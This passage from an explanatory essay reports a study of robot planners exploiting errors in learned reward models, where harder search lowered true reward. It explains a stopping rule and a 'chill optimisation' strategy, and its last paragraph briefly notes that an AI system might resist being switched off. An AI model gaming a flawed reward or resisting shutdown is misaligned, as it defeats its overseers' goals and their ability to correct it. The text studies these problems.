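In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) measured how much harm a stronger search does when only the reward is wrong. Their simulated robots started from a policy that copied recorded behaviour. At each step, the planner made 256 noisy variations of that policy's next 20 actions, ran them in the true simulator and scored them with a reward model. It then averaged these plans, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and carried out the first action of the result. A hard search gave the top-scoring plans almost all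 the weight, while a gentle search favoured them less strongly.

The reward models learned from comparisons of pairs of recorded clips. Some comparisons came from crowd workers or Bakshi and Bose, and others were synthetic. The table shows the true reward the robots earned. The last column is for a stopping rule Bakshi and Bose derived.

| Task and comparisons | Copied policy, no search | Hard search with true reward | Gentle search with learned reward | Hard search with learned reward | Stopping rule |
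|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running, crowd workers | 412 | 980 | 480 | 262 | 357 |
| Hopping, crowd workers | 502 | 396 | 468 | 356 | 539 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 synthetic | 898 | 1,090 | 707 | 504 | 840 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human | 898 | 1,090 | 851 | 216 | 852 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic | 1,111 | 1,139 | 950 | 436 | 959 |

With the human comparisons, hard search earned 76% less than the copied policy. Under hard search, the robot opened the drawer in 0 of 20 runs because it pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle. The copied policy opened it in 10 of 10. With synthetic comparisons, hard search sometimes left the arm in a corner that the recordings never covered and that the reward model scored too highly. The hopping robot did badly even with the true reward, because its plans covered only 20 steps and it often fell over later than that. Bakshi and Bose still found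 losses from a learned reward when they replaced the simulator with a learned one.

### Why accuracy gave no warning

The reward model for human comparisons was the most accurate of all on held-out pairs (comparisons kept back from training), ordering 97% of them correctly, but it was the worst to plan with. Held-out pairs come from the recordings, whereas the planner has to choose among slight variations on one plan. One reward model for the drawer ordered 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its scores for the planner's proposals correlated only 0.07 with the proposals' true values.

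The most important of the 300 human comparisons were the 55 in which the person couldn't tell which clip was better. When Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. It did equally well after they dropped 55 random pairs. When they dropped the 55 close pairs instead, it never opened the drawer.

### How the stopping rule works

Let σ be the standard deviation of the reward model's errors across the planner's proposals. An error that is the same for every proposal doesn't matter, because it leaves their ranking unchanged. Let wᵢ be the weight of plan i divided by an equal share, and let s be the square root of the average of (wᵢ − 1)². Equal weights give s = 0. Putting equal weight on the best quarter, which is quantilisation with q at 25%, gives about 1.7. Choosing only the best of 256 plans gives about 16. Bakshi and Bose prove that

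true gain ≥ estimated gain − σs

and that no better guarantee is possible from σ alone. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and σ is 0.5. The best quarter has an estimated gain of about 1.27, so the true gain is at least 0.4. The single best plan has an estimated gain of about 2.8, but its true gain could be as low as −5.2.

The planner should therefore search harder only while each extra unit of s adds more than σ to the estimated gain. If σ is at least as large as the standard deviation of the scores, no amount of search guarantees a gain, and the planner should weight all its proposals equally.

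The difficulty is estimating σ. Bakshi and Bose tried using the disagreement among five reward models, but this underestimated σ by a factor of up to 2.8, because models trained on the same comparisons make the same mistakes. They then ranked the two proposals in each of 100 pairs from the planner and counted how often the reward model gave the same ranking. If it does so for 75% of pairs, their formula gives a correlation of 0.71 between the scores and true value, and sets σ at 0.71 times the standard deviation of the scores. If it does so for only 50%, the planner doesn't search.

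With this rule, the robot succeeded in every run on the drawer and plate tasks and kept 86% to 94% of the copied policy's reward. But in four of the five rows of the table, it would have earned more by following the copied policy without planning. Averaging noisy plans lowers the reward even with equal weights, as the drawer score of 852 shows. The rule was also too cautious on a window-opening task, where search always helped. The robot earned 295 without search and up to 392 with hard search, but got only part of that gain with the rule.

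These tests used the true reward to rank the 100 pairs, which a real robot couldn't do. When one of the two researchers ranked them by eye, the rule relied on a reward model trained on the same person's judgments, and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. Correcting for the many pairs that the person had called ties restored success to 10 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, the planner barely searched and also succeeded every time. A person's rankings can't reveal a mistake that the reward model has learned from that person.

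### Stopping when things get worse

Neth considers a strategy he calls chill optimisation. People optimise the best proxy they have, stop if true value starts to fall, and look for a better proxy before they continue. They don't need to estimate σ, only to know whether things are getting better or worse. True value might fall straight away, so the strategy doesn't guarantee any improvement.

The grower does well if she can change her dose gradually. If she adds 0.5 each year, her profit rises from 10 to 14 at a dose of 2, then falls to 13.75 at 2.5. She goes back to 2, having lost 0.25 of profit in one year.

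Neth mainly worries that people may not notice harm in time. Suppose the fertiliser affects the farmer's harvest only three years later. By the time she sees the first fall in profit, she is already applying a dose of 4, and her next three harvests will earn 13, 11.75 and 10. It may also be hard to tell what caused a fall. If the weather makes her yearly profit vary with a standard deviation of 2, she would need about 1,000 harvests at each dose to detect a difference of 0.25 reliably. Larger falls are easier to notice, but she will already have lost that profit when she notices them.

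Stopping also doesn't repair damage. If a dose of 2.5 ruined her soil for good, she would learn this only from the harvest that followed. The strategy is safest when each step is small, its effects appear quickly and someone can reverse it.

The optimiser must also let people stop it. Neth thinks chill optimisation is plausible for public policy, although institutions may have reasons to continue with a failing measure. An AI system might resist being switched off, but he argues that preventing such resistance is probably easier than finding the best proxy for every situation.
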